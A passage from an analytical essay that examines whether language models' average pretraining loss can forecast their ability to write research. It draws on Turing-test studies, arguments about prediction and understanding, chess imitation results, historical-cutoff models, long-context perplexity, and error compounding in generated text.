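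The judge could instead be a referee who ignores style and checks the proofs. This referee would catch the coin tosser within a paper and would never object to the verbal habit. Passing would then be good evidence of competence, but the referee would be grading the work, and a model's average loss would no longer predict the verdict. This is because the slowdown formula assumes that judges pick up all kinds of evidence at the same reduced rate, while a good referee deliberately ignores evidence from style.

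### Two minutes with a stranger

In a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. According to *Who are you?*, they were right in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against bots.

Liu used this game to estimate the slowdown. A message could have at most 100 characters, and each side typically wrote 30 to 50 tokens in total. Players who are right 60% of the time have odds of 6 to 4, or 0.41 nats of evidence, and those who are right 70% of the time have 0.85 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens gives roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. The bots ran on several models, but Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4, whose reducible loss is 0.14 nats per token on the original constants. An ideal judge would therefore gather evidence 5 to 14 times faster than the players did. With this slowdown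 instead of 53, the compute requirement in the worked example rises to between $2 \times 10^{38}$ and $10^{41}$ FLOP.

The range is less reliable than it looks. Without intermediate rounding, it becomes 5 to 17, or 3 to 10 with the refitted constants. The step from accuracy to evidence also contains a mistake. Players who are right 60% of the time hold 0.41 nats of evidence in the right direction in six games out of ten, but the same amount in the wrong direction in the other four. Their average is only 0.08 nats, and the average accumulates at the rate of the KL divergence. For players who are right 70% of the time, the average is 0.34 nats. With this correction, the original constants give a slowdown of 12 to 84, or somewhat less if some games were much more revealing than others. This range includes the 53 that came from polling Epoch's staff, but it is too wide for the agreement to mean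 much.

The estimate also combines a loss on web text with a test on chat, and the bots played characters their designers had written. Players could ask questions, while the judge in the Direct Approach only reads.

The game is evidence against one version of the slowdown. Over 40 tokens from GPT-4, an ideal judge would collect more than 5 nats of evidence on average, or odds of over 200 to 1, and would rarely be wrong. Dividing all the evidence by a constant never changes which side it favors, so if Barnett and Besiroglu's slow judge has to guess when time runs out, it will guess the same as the ideal judge. Since players were wrong in about a third of the games, they must have missed or misread evidence.

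### When judges prefer the machine

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, have run a series of more controlled tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. In both tests, interrogators talked to one partner at a time.

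Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's original format, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the machine as the human half the time.

| Machine | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
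|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed when it was instructed to show less of what it knew, by adopting the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who never ends a sentence with a period, usually writes fewer than five words, and doesn't pretend to know much. Without the persona, it lost most of its games, even though its network and knowledge were the same. This is a real case of a model that people could tell apart from a human by its style.

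The 73% is also a problem for the slowdown factor, because it means interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 in only 27% of games, which is worse than chance. A judge who updates too slowly, or who notices only part of the evidence, does no worse than chance on average. To do worse, judges must misread the evidence, as Sempere suspected they did. An ideal judge might have found the persona easy to spot. For example, if one person in 20 writes in that style and the model does so nine times in ten, the style alone multiplies the odds that the writer is the model by 18.

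Interrogators mostly didn't test for competence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often based their verdicts on linguistic style and the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when the reason was that a witness didn't know something an AI would know. ELIZA, which has almost no competence, did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because interrogators didn't think an AI would be so rude.

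Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part but deny that a model could win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the person it is up against. This would be more convincing if the conversations were longer. The median game had eight messages. If the machine sent half of them and kept each to fewer than five words, the interrogator had fewer than 20 words from it to judge. A person can show little ability in so few words, so a machine needs little ability to match them. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) reports that language models now routinely pass in casual settings, and that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

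This evidence shows that lay judges' verdicts on short texts can't support the premise. It doesn't refute the premise at the length the forecasts require, since 20 words is about a thousandth of 21,000 tokens.

### Whether one slowdown factor is enough

A single constant would have to hold for different judges, models and lengths of text, and the evidence on judges is mixed. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting the models. In the 2025 test, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. Undergraduates did better than online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Llama with the persona won 45% of its games against the undergraduates and 65% against the online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and paying people for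 correct answers, to find out whether anyone can reliably tell models from humans.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whole social-media-style discussions. Participants had more trouble picking out the human conversation when the alternative came from Llama 3 70B than when it came from GPT-4o, which is generally the more capable model. The researchers also expected longer conversations to be easier to identify, as the threshold formula implies, but found no significant effect of length. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because a real effect can fail to reach significance and very short conversations did seem harder to identify.

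Software may be a better judge than people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games into a test in which language models must pick out the human. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) has people and GPT models judge the same written answers. These designs let researchers compare judges who can only read, as in the Direct Approach. The comparison matters for the forecasts because, if better models are also better judges, the slowdown will shrink as the loss falls, and the threshold will move further away as the models approach it.

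Barnett and Besiroglu designed an experiment partly to test whether the slowdown is constant, and predicted that it would be. Volunteers would practice extensively and earn rewards for deciding quickly and for being right about 90% of the time when they claim 90% confidence. The tests above fix the time judges have instead of the confidence they must reach, and nobody knows how fast an ideal judge would have gathered evidence from the same chats.

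That last quantity also makes it hard to run the experiment as proposed. Barnett and Besiroglu say one can calculate the ideal judge's performance from the KL divergence, but the calculation requires the true probability of human text. Liu gives the example of the phrase "technically fork", which a person could write but which may never appear in the collection of human texts. Its probability is above zero, but nobody knows the value. One could use $L - E$ from a scaling law instead, but then any error in the floor $E$ carries over to the slowdown.

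Liu proposes having people distinguish between two language models, or between two versions of the same model that differ only in how randomly they choose words, so that both sets of probabilities are known exactly. Players could pay a few cents of play money for each additional character and bet on the answer when they felt ready. This would cleanly measure how slowly people use evidence. But the skill tested would be noticing a change in randomness, and someone who is good at that might still miss a false lemma.

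## Whether perfect prediction of human text would include the ability to do research

A model with no reducible loss would assign every next token its true probability. No judge, however skilled, could tell its papers from human papers just by reading them, because its papers would have no defects that human papers lack. Whether such a model could do research depends on what it takes to predict the text that researchers write.

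### Why prediction might require understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that a network that predicts text very accurately learns some representation of the process that produced it. He called text "a projection of the world" in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues, in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and names the murderer. To predict that name well, a reader has to work out who did it. By the same reasoning, predicting the next line of a proof takes some grasp of the mathematics, and predicting a table of results takes some grasp of whatever the researchers measured.

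*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes what a model would have to learn as its loss falls. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies brings this down to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and after that the improvements get very small. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit to its loss there, or 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Calling a character dead ten sentences after saying they were alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because a model that has learned everything easy can improve only by learning things like logic, causality and what people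 intend.

Gwern took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny that a model with a lower loss truly understands everything. People actually predict text much worse than that, but the argument about what is left to learn doesn't depend on how well people predict text.

Whether perfect prediction of human text would include the ability to do research depends on whether models learn facts about the world and not only the habits of writers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explicitly assumes that they do, because a single fact, such as "compound C has property P", can explain what people write in many different contexts, while an explanation based on who tends to write what has to cover each context separately. This is plausible for facts that are reflected in many documents. But researchers want to find out about properties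 that nobody has measured yet, and those don't explain much existing text.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so a model trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write "3233, 53, 61", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. To predict "53" after "3233", a model has to factor the number, which is easy with four digits and practically impossible with many hundreds. Similarly, to predict the results section of a paper, a model would have to foresee results that the researchers only had to record. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the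 same argument against the common objection that a model can't surpass the smartest writers in its training data.

Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters under the post agreed that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but rejected this claim because it compares nearly perfect performance on one task with ordinary human performance on another. Predicting the signals from your own retina perfectly would also be superhumanly hard, and people get by with rough predictions. The commenters are right, and their objection also applies to the proxy claim, because a task can have room for superhuman ability without a model at any particular loss having that ability.

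The example of the primes also creates a problem for forecasts. Once the text gives the product, the factors are determined, so they add nothing to the entropy of the text. But a transformer does only a limited amount of computation before each token, and no realistic one could factor a very large number in that computation, so the loss on the factors would stay high even as the model grew. Something similar could happen with research, since a mathematician may have spent a month looking for a lemma that the model has to predict in one pass. If larger transformers barely improve on such tokens, a fitted scaling law will include the loss on them in its irreducible term $E$. A model could then get close to $E$ while being unable to find the lemmas.

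### What the tokens of a paper depend on

A biochemistry paper might read, "We heated the enzyme for ten minutes. Its activity fell from 80 to 20 units, a loss of 75%."

Most of these words follow the conventions of such papers, with some freedom in the wording. If half of all authors would write "fell" and the other half "dropped", even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.69 nats at that word.

The "75" can be calculated from the 80 and the 20. If writers get such calculations wrong one time in a hundred, with the errors spread evenly over ten values, a perfect predictor's average loss on the result is about 0.08 nats. A model that can't calculate percentages and assigns equal probability to 20 numbers has a loss of about 3 nats.

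Only the experiment could determine the "20". Suppose that everything known about the enzyme leaves 32 values equally likely. A perfect predictor has a loss of $\ln 32 = 3.47$ nats. A model that knows no biochemistry and spreads its probability evenly over 100 values has a loss of 4.61 nats. The 1.14-nat difference is reducible because a better model could learn which results are plausible, but no model could reduce the loss below 3.47 nats.

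The following table extends this to a paper of average length. The numbers are invented, but they total 1.81 nats per token for the floor and 0.15 for Chinchilla's reducible loss, close to the refitted values of 1.82 and 0.16.

| What settles the token | Number of tokens | Irreducible loss (nats per paper) | Reducible loss of an imperfect model (nats per paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention and choice of words | 5,000 | 9,750 | 250 |
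| Reasoning from the text so far | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| The experiment | 100 | 350 | 110 |
| Total | 5,600 | 10,150 | 860 |

The argument for the proxy depends on how much of the loss comes from the reasoning tokens. It looks good with these numbers, because the Direct Approach's worked example allows about 31 nats of reducible loss per paper, and the model can't get that low without learning nearly all of the reasoning. But if the reasoning tokens contributed only 30 nats to begin with, the model could reach the threshold by predicting everything else perfectly and learning none of the reasoning.

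The 350 nats raise a different problem. Training on more text can't remove them, because the result isn't in the text that comes before it. When the model writes a paper, it has to choose a result from the 32 plausible values, and it will choose them with the right frequencies. So a model with zero reducible loss can write papers that even an ideal judge couldn't distinguish from real ones by reading them, although nobody ran the experiments.

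A model that cannot predict a measured value can be connected to a laboratory, where people or machines run the experiment and add the value to the text. The model then has to choose the experiment and interpret the result, and predicting methods and discussion sections well requires some skill at both. Barnett accepted a commenter's point that most science requires looking at the world. He said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he called it a questionable assumption that transformative AI would follow. Mathematics largely avoids the problem because a proof contains no measurements.

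### Work that isn't on the page

Scientific papers leave out much of the work behind them, such as failed attempts, abandoned hypotheses, and the tricks needed to get an instrument working. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models communication as an exchange in which the speaker can leave out whatever is clear from the context shared with the listener. For a scientific paper, this context includes years of laboratory training.

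Sutskever's reply to this kind of objection is that information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, and models train on enough text to pick it up. For example, a network trained only on text has never seen a color, yet it correctly places red closer to orange than to blue. A person hears perhaps one or two billion words in a lifetime, while a model can train on trillions. He therefore thinks a large amount of text can substitute for a smaller amount of direct experience, and he doubts there is a sharp line between what text can and can't teach.

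A model can learn a lot about colors from text because people mention them all the time, even when they aren't trying to teach anyone about them. Failed experiments are harder to learn about because scientists often don't write them down. A model could learn something about them from theses, online forums and replies to reviewers, but probably much less than about successful experiments.

The order of a paper also limits how much a model can reduce its loss by learning to do research. A paper usually states its main result in the abstract and a theorem before its proof, whereas a detective novel gives the clues before the solution. The model has to predict the result once, from little evidence, and can copy it after that. For the rest of the paper, it can reduce its loss by learning to justify a conclusion it has already read, which is usually easier than reaching that conclusion. Perfect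 prediction would still require assigning the right probability to every result in every abstract, but those results make up few of the tokens.

Papers contain little of the thinking that led to their results, so a model that writes in the style of a finished paper gives the result without first writing out that thinking. Models seem to need this step. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said models seemed bad at multistep reasoning, Sutskever answered that they are quite good at it when they can think out loud and bad when they have to do it mentally.

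### Knowing an answer and working one out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks general intelligence means being able to figure out how to do unfamiliar things, and he contrasts this with the view that it means knowing how to do lots of things. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that perplexity mixes the two. A model could lower its loss on the reasoning tokens in the table above by working out the conclusions, or by remembering them from another paper that reported the same finding.

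Gwern argues that memorizing eventually becomes impractical. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and about 8 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, but one procedure handles them all. A network may start by memorizing examples, but with enough of them, the simplest model that predicts the data accurately "just is arithmetic".

This argument is convincing for skills that help predict text in millions of places, and some research skills may be among them. For example, many papers rule out alternative explanations, so a model that can do this in general will predict many papers better. But the idea that makes a paper worth publishing may appear there for the first time, so a model can learn to have such ideas only from what they have in common with earlier ones.

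A commenter in the same thread objected that important new papers lie outside the distribution of past papers, so the method might only measure how well a model rehashes what people already know. Barnett thought this was a good point, but answered that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggested to him that models learn how to do what writers do and don't just copy the distribution. But original poems are weak evidence that a model could do research, since almost any long text is new, while a scientific finding also has to be true.

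The objection is also partly confused, because the true distribution $p$ covers everything people might write, including discoveries nobody has made yet, and gives them some probability. The difficulty, as Sempere noted, is that the training data contains no future papers. A model could match past papers perfectly and still predict papers from the next decade badly, and testing it on other papers from the same years as the training data wouldn't reveal this.

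Sutskever hopes that a good enough predictor could go beyond its data. He told Patel that you could ask the model what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. He expected the model to extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Pretraining loss is weak evidence of whether this would work, because the data contains nothing written by that imaginary person. Two models with the same loss could give very different answers.

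### Human errors and chess players

Human-written papers contain mistakes, and a perfect predictor has to give those mistakes the right probability. If one in twenty papers in a field has a fatal flaw, so will one in twenty of the papers the predictor generates in that field.

Yudkowsky replies that predicting an error is different from being prone to it. An actress who knows you well enough to play you, errors included, isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are. A model could therefore have abilities that its ordinary output doesn't show, and the practical question is how to elicit them.

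Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this with chess. They first proved that perfect prediction isn't enough in a simple setting. Suppose $k$ experts all face the same situations and contribute equally to the data. A perfect predictor $\hat f$ then behaves like a randomly chosen expert, so its average reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

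A model can never beat the best expert if it chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the data. It can beat the best expert if its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses, is lowered. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely option. Suppose that in some position, every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A perfect predictor plays the best move 40% of the time at normal temperature, but almost always at a temperature near zero. The researchers describe this as a majority vote among the players.

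Researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of online chess games. The training data didn't include the rules or the players' ratings, and each model saw only games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. They attribute the other two models' gains to a fairly small number of positions where low-temperature sampling, which acts like a majority vote over the players' moves, avoids a blunder.

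These results refute the simple claim that a model can't do better than the people it learned from, but they are less encouraging for research. A vote helps when experts make different mistakes, but when most of a field shares a false belief, voting makes the model repeat that belief every time. If one physicist in a thousand would propose the right new theory, a model sampled at low temperature will almost certainly not propose it.

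### The order in which skills arrive

An argument about perfect prediction doesn't establish what a model can do while its predictions are still imperfect. Gwern found the theory "logically impeccable" but unconvincing for this reason. He worried that learning subtle reasoning might require more text than exists or impossibly large models, or that a network might keep absorbing facts without getting better at thinking. After GPT-3, he concluded that these fears were mistaken, because a large drop in loss had come with new abilities. He also admitted that he didn't know which abilities the next drop would bring, and knew of no one who did.

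*larger language models may disappoint you* describes a scenario in which GPT-3's gains wouldn't help, because most of the abilities that matter for general intelligence would depend on the last small reduction in loss before it reaches the entropy of text. Researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish that reduction from noise.

Sutskever's detective novel example involves an even smaller effect on average loss than the false lemma in a proof. A model that guesses at random among eight suspects has a loss of 2.08 nats at the murderer's name, which adds 0.00002 nats per token over a novel of 100,000 tokens. The model could therefore meet the Direct Approach's threshold of 0.0055 nats per token without ever solving a mystery.

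A low average loss can also hide poor prediction of research papers. Suppose scientific papers make up 1% of the text. A model that predicted everything else perfectly could meet the threshold with a reducible loss of 0.55 nats per token on papers, more than twice Chinchilla's overall reducible loss under either fit. Such a model is unlikely, since much of what helps predict papers also helps predict other text. Still, a forecaster who cares about research should measure the loss on research papers, preferably on the tokens that take reasoning to predict.

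### Models that stop at a date

One way to test whether prediction leads to discovery is to train a model only on old text and check whether it arrives at later findings. The commenter who cited Byrnes proposed a test of this kind, in which a model would be given only what Newton knew before he found his laws of motion. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model that could be used for such a test, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on inventions like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the machines in Turing's 1936 paper, but report no results from such tests.

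On short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, talkie's loss rises after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found a similar rise around the cutoff dates of several historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The rise is hard to interpret as a failure of foresight, because nobody could have predicted most of these events in 1930, and even a perfect predictor's loss would probably rise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, reports that other models of older text also show a rise after 1840, including some whose training text doesn't end there. The measure reflects how much a model has read about each year.

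A programming test is better evidence about new skills, because no text from before 1931 contains Python code. Levine and colleagues showed historical models some examples of Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few, and performance improved slowly but steadily with model size, though all of them did far worse than models trained on the modern web. Every correct solution was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. These results show some ability to work out something new, but very little so far.

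Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany have leaked into Talkie, although The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. If a historical model described an invention made after its cutoff date, the researchers would have to show that the invention did not appear anywhere in the training text, such as in a footnote or a misdated document.

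The GPT-1900 models come closer to scientific discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one that starts from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and is trained further on physics texts. It is then trained, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to explain observations that contradicted the physics of the time, such as the photoelectric effect. It scores 0.58 on its developer's physics test. But the observations were chosen by someone who already knew they mattered, and the model was rewarded for reasoning about them. The standard base model also includes some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version.

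Because of the reinforcement learning, the score can't show what prediction alone achieved. The same is true of results from the AI systems researchers use today. Developers post-train these systems, so a good paper or proof from one doesn't show that pretraining supplied the ability, and a bad one doesn't rule out that better prediction would have. A cleaner test would use base models of increasing size with the same cutoff date. Researchers could give each model the evidence available at that date and measure whether models with lower loss assign a higher probability to the later discovery.

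## Whether an average over tokens captures coherence and agency over long work

Loss is an average over single tokens, and a model could have a low average and still fail at long work, such as a months-long research project in which a decision from the first week may determine what is right in the last. One reason is that few tokens depend on a plan or on something far back in the text, so a model can get them wrong with almost no effect on the average. The other is that when researchers measure loss, the model makes every prediction from human text, but when it works, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

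### Few tokens depend on distant text

Suppose a program of 21,000 tokens begins with a declaration that all distances are in meters. At 20 later places, about a thousand tokens apart, the code has to name the unit, and nothing nearby shows which one it is. A model that can use only the last few hundred tokens guesses meters or feet with equal probability each time. This adds $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats to its loss on the whole program, or 0.00066 nats per token, about an eighth of the margin in the Direct Approach's worked example. But if the model writes such a program itself, all 20 units will match the declaration only about once in a million attempts.

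Dilution can also make average loss rank models in the wrong order. A model that always gets the unit right still has the higher average loss if its loss on other tokens is 0.001 nats per token higher, for instance because it predicts programmers' variable names less accurately.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts scores on short tasks well, but cites three studies in which perplexity on long texts didn't track how well models understood them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text.

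Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced perplexity's weakness as a measure of long-context ability to averaging over all tokens. They started with LongEval, a test where a model must find a number in one line of a very long list. Most of the answer is a set phrase that any model can predict from the question. Perplexity on the number itself tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to accuracy.

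Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues had a strong model predict each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last $K$ tokens:

$$\text{gain}(x_i) = \ln P(x_i \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \ln P(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

In the main experiment, $K$ was 4,096. Fang and colleagues counted a token as a key token if the gain was more than 2 nats, which means the distant text made it at least 7.4 times as likely, and if the strong model gave it a probability of at least 13.5% given the full text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain that large. The researchers then correlated the perplexity of various models on these reports with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A perfect proxy would have a correlation of −1.

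| Benchmark | Perplexity on all tokens | Perplexity on key tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

So the model's predictions contain the information, but the average over all tokens hides it. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suspect that weighting all tokens equally also harms training. Fang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on books. After 200 steps, the model scored 24% on LongEval with the usual loss and 46% with extra weight on tokens that benefit from distant text. The gain was much smaller in some of their other experiments.

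The correlations compare a diverse set of models, so they don't show that loss fails to track long-context ability within one family as it grows. Average loss also depends on distant text, since Scheibner and colleagues found that it is still falling when the context reaches 10,000 characters. Perplexity on key tokens isn't always a better measure. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare ways of writing out short chains of reasoning, and its correlation was 0.60 or 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that key-token estimates were often unstable for texts with fewer than 10 key tokens, and left those texts out.

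A bigger limit for measuring research ability is that LongEval tests whether a model can find a number, which is much easier than following a plan. The definition of a key token also excludes tokens that the strong model can't predict even with the full text. Suppose researchers realize on page 40 of a report that an assumption from page 2 was wrong. If the strong model can't predict the words that say so, they don't count as key tokens, even though they depend on distant text more than almost anything else in the report.

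### LeCun's compounding errors

Averaging loss over only the key tokens still does not account for feedback, in which a wrong token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, argues that this dooms models that write one token at a time. In the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, writes $e$ for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

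$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially with length. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Here is what the formula gives for a few error rates:

| Error rate per token ($e$) | Length with a 50% chance of being correct | Chance that a 5,600-token paper is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | about $4 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 57% |

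The algebra is right, but it depends on assumptions about errors. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a similar slide from a New York University seminar, with the added condition "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula also assumes a constant error rate and, most importantly, that a model never recovers from an error.

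A model that can recover from mistakes stays on track far more often than LeCun's formula predicts. Suppose a model goes off track with a probability of 0.1% per token, and once off track, recovers with a probability of 1% per token. In the long run it is on track $0.01/(0.01+0.001)$, or 91%, of the time, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.4% for a paper. The 91% is the chance that the model is on track at the end, so it matters only if the model can fix its earlier mistakes before handing in the work.

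Models sometimes recover from mistakes. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model that reasons step by step can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so its chance of being wrong can fall as well as rise. Software such as a proof checker can also help by rejecting an invalid step so that the model can try another. Miranda proposes testing whether a statistical model that allows for recovery fits success rates at different lengths better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results yet.

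Even if LeCun's formula were right, a forecaster couldn't get $e$ from the loss. For example, the model whose proofs are always correct despite a verbal habit has a substantial reducible loss but an $e$ of zero.

### Copying an expert

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy an expert's recorded actions, have studied feedback for much longer. Pretraining is a case of it, with people as the experts and tokens as the actions. The classic result is due to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose that a learner picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step the expert would face, and that a task has $H$ steps, each worth at most one point. The learner's expected shortfall is then at most on the order of

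$$\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives why the expected loss can grow with the square of the task length $H$. A learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining $H-t+1$ points, and summing the expected loss over all $t$ gives a bound proportional to $\varepsilon H^2$. For example, if a self-driving car has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back, it loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step drive, but 368 steps of a 1,000-step drive. If it could return to the road at once, it would lose on average 0.1 steps of the shorter drive and 1 step of the longer one.

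The car gets lost because the expert's recordings contain no examples of driving through a field. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives this explanation and proposes a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner gets into. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, as long as a single bad action doesn't do lasting damage.

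Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that learners who minimize the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does, can often avoid a shortfall that grows with the square of the task's length without this interaction, which had long seemed necessary. Their results assume that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the total reward has a fixed range, such as a single pass or fail at the end, the number of recordings the learner needs doesn't depend on the length of the task. If every step earns up to a point and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length. If the expert acts partly at random, as writers do, the shortfall again grows with the square of the length, unless it's possible to recover from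 bad actions.

Transformers use the same parameters for every token. The assumption that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert being imitated is close to the assumption that lets forecasters treat irreducible loss as the entropy of text. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks didn't make them worse. Length mostly didn't matter in text-generation experiments either, though those results were less clear-cut.

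So compounding error isn't inevitable. But these theorems hold the number of recordings fixed, and longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task gets longer. The Direct Approach instead holds the error per token fixed to estimate how long a text can get.

### What a small loss guarantees

A result called Pinsker's inequality gives the connection between loss and the text a model writes from its own output. Over $n$ tokens, the KL divergence adds up to $n(L-E)$, if $E$ is the entropy. Take any outcome, such as a paper being free of serious mistakes. The difference between how often it happens in human text and in the model's own text is at most

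$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,(L-E)}{2}}$$

This answers LeCun in principle, because a model with a small enough reducible loss can't derail much more often than people do. At 0.0055 nats per token, however, the bound reaches 1 after 364 tokens and guarantees nothing from there on. For the bound to guarantee that a model's 5,600-token papers are sound about as often as human ones, to within ten percentage points, the reducible loss would have to be below 0.0000036 nats per token. Reaching that would take about $10^{55}$ FLOP on the original Chinchilla constants and about $10^{50}$ on the refit. Actual models may do far better than this worst case, but only measurements can show whether they do.

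### Drift in generated text

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the first measurement of this kind in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They recorded how uncertain language models were about each next word while writing long texts. This uncertainty rose as the models wrote, whereas it would have stayed close to their loss on human text if their writing had resembled it. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the corresponding figure rose to 61.2 in its own long texts, a difference of 0.95 nats per word. The increase for the three other models tested was between 0.21 and 0.51 nats.

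Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether larger models drift less. They used four families of base models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, and three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For 5,000 examples of each kind, they gave each model a 128-token passage, plus the prompt or problem if there was one, and had it continue the passage for up to 1,024 tokens. They then compared the model's average uncertainty in its own text with its loss on the human original.

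On the human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end, while in the models' own text, uncertainty kept rising. For articles and stories, the gap between the two shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger has a gap only about a fifth smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size makes the gap about three quarters smaller.

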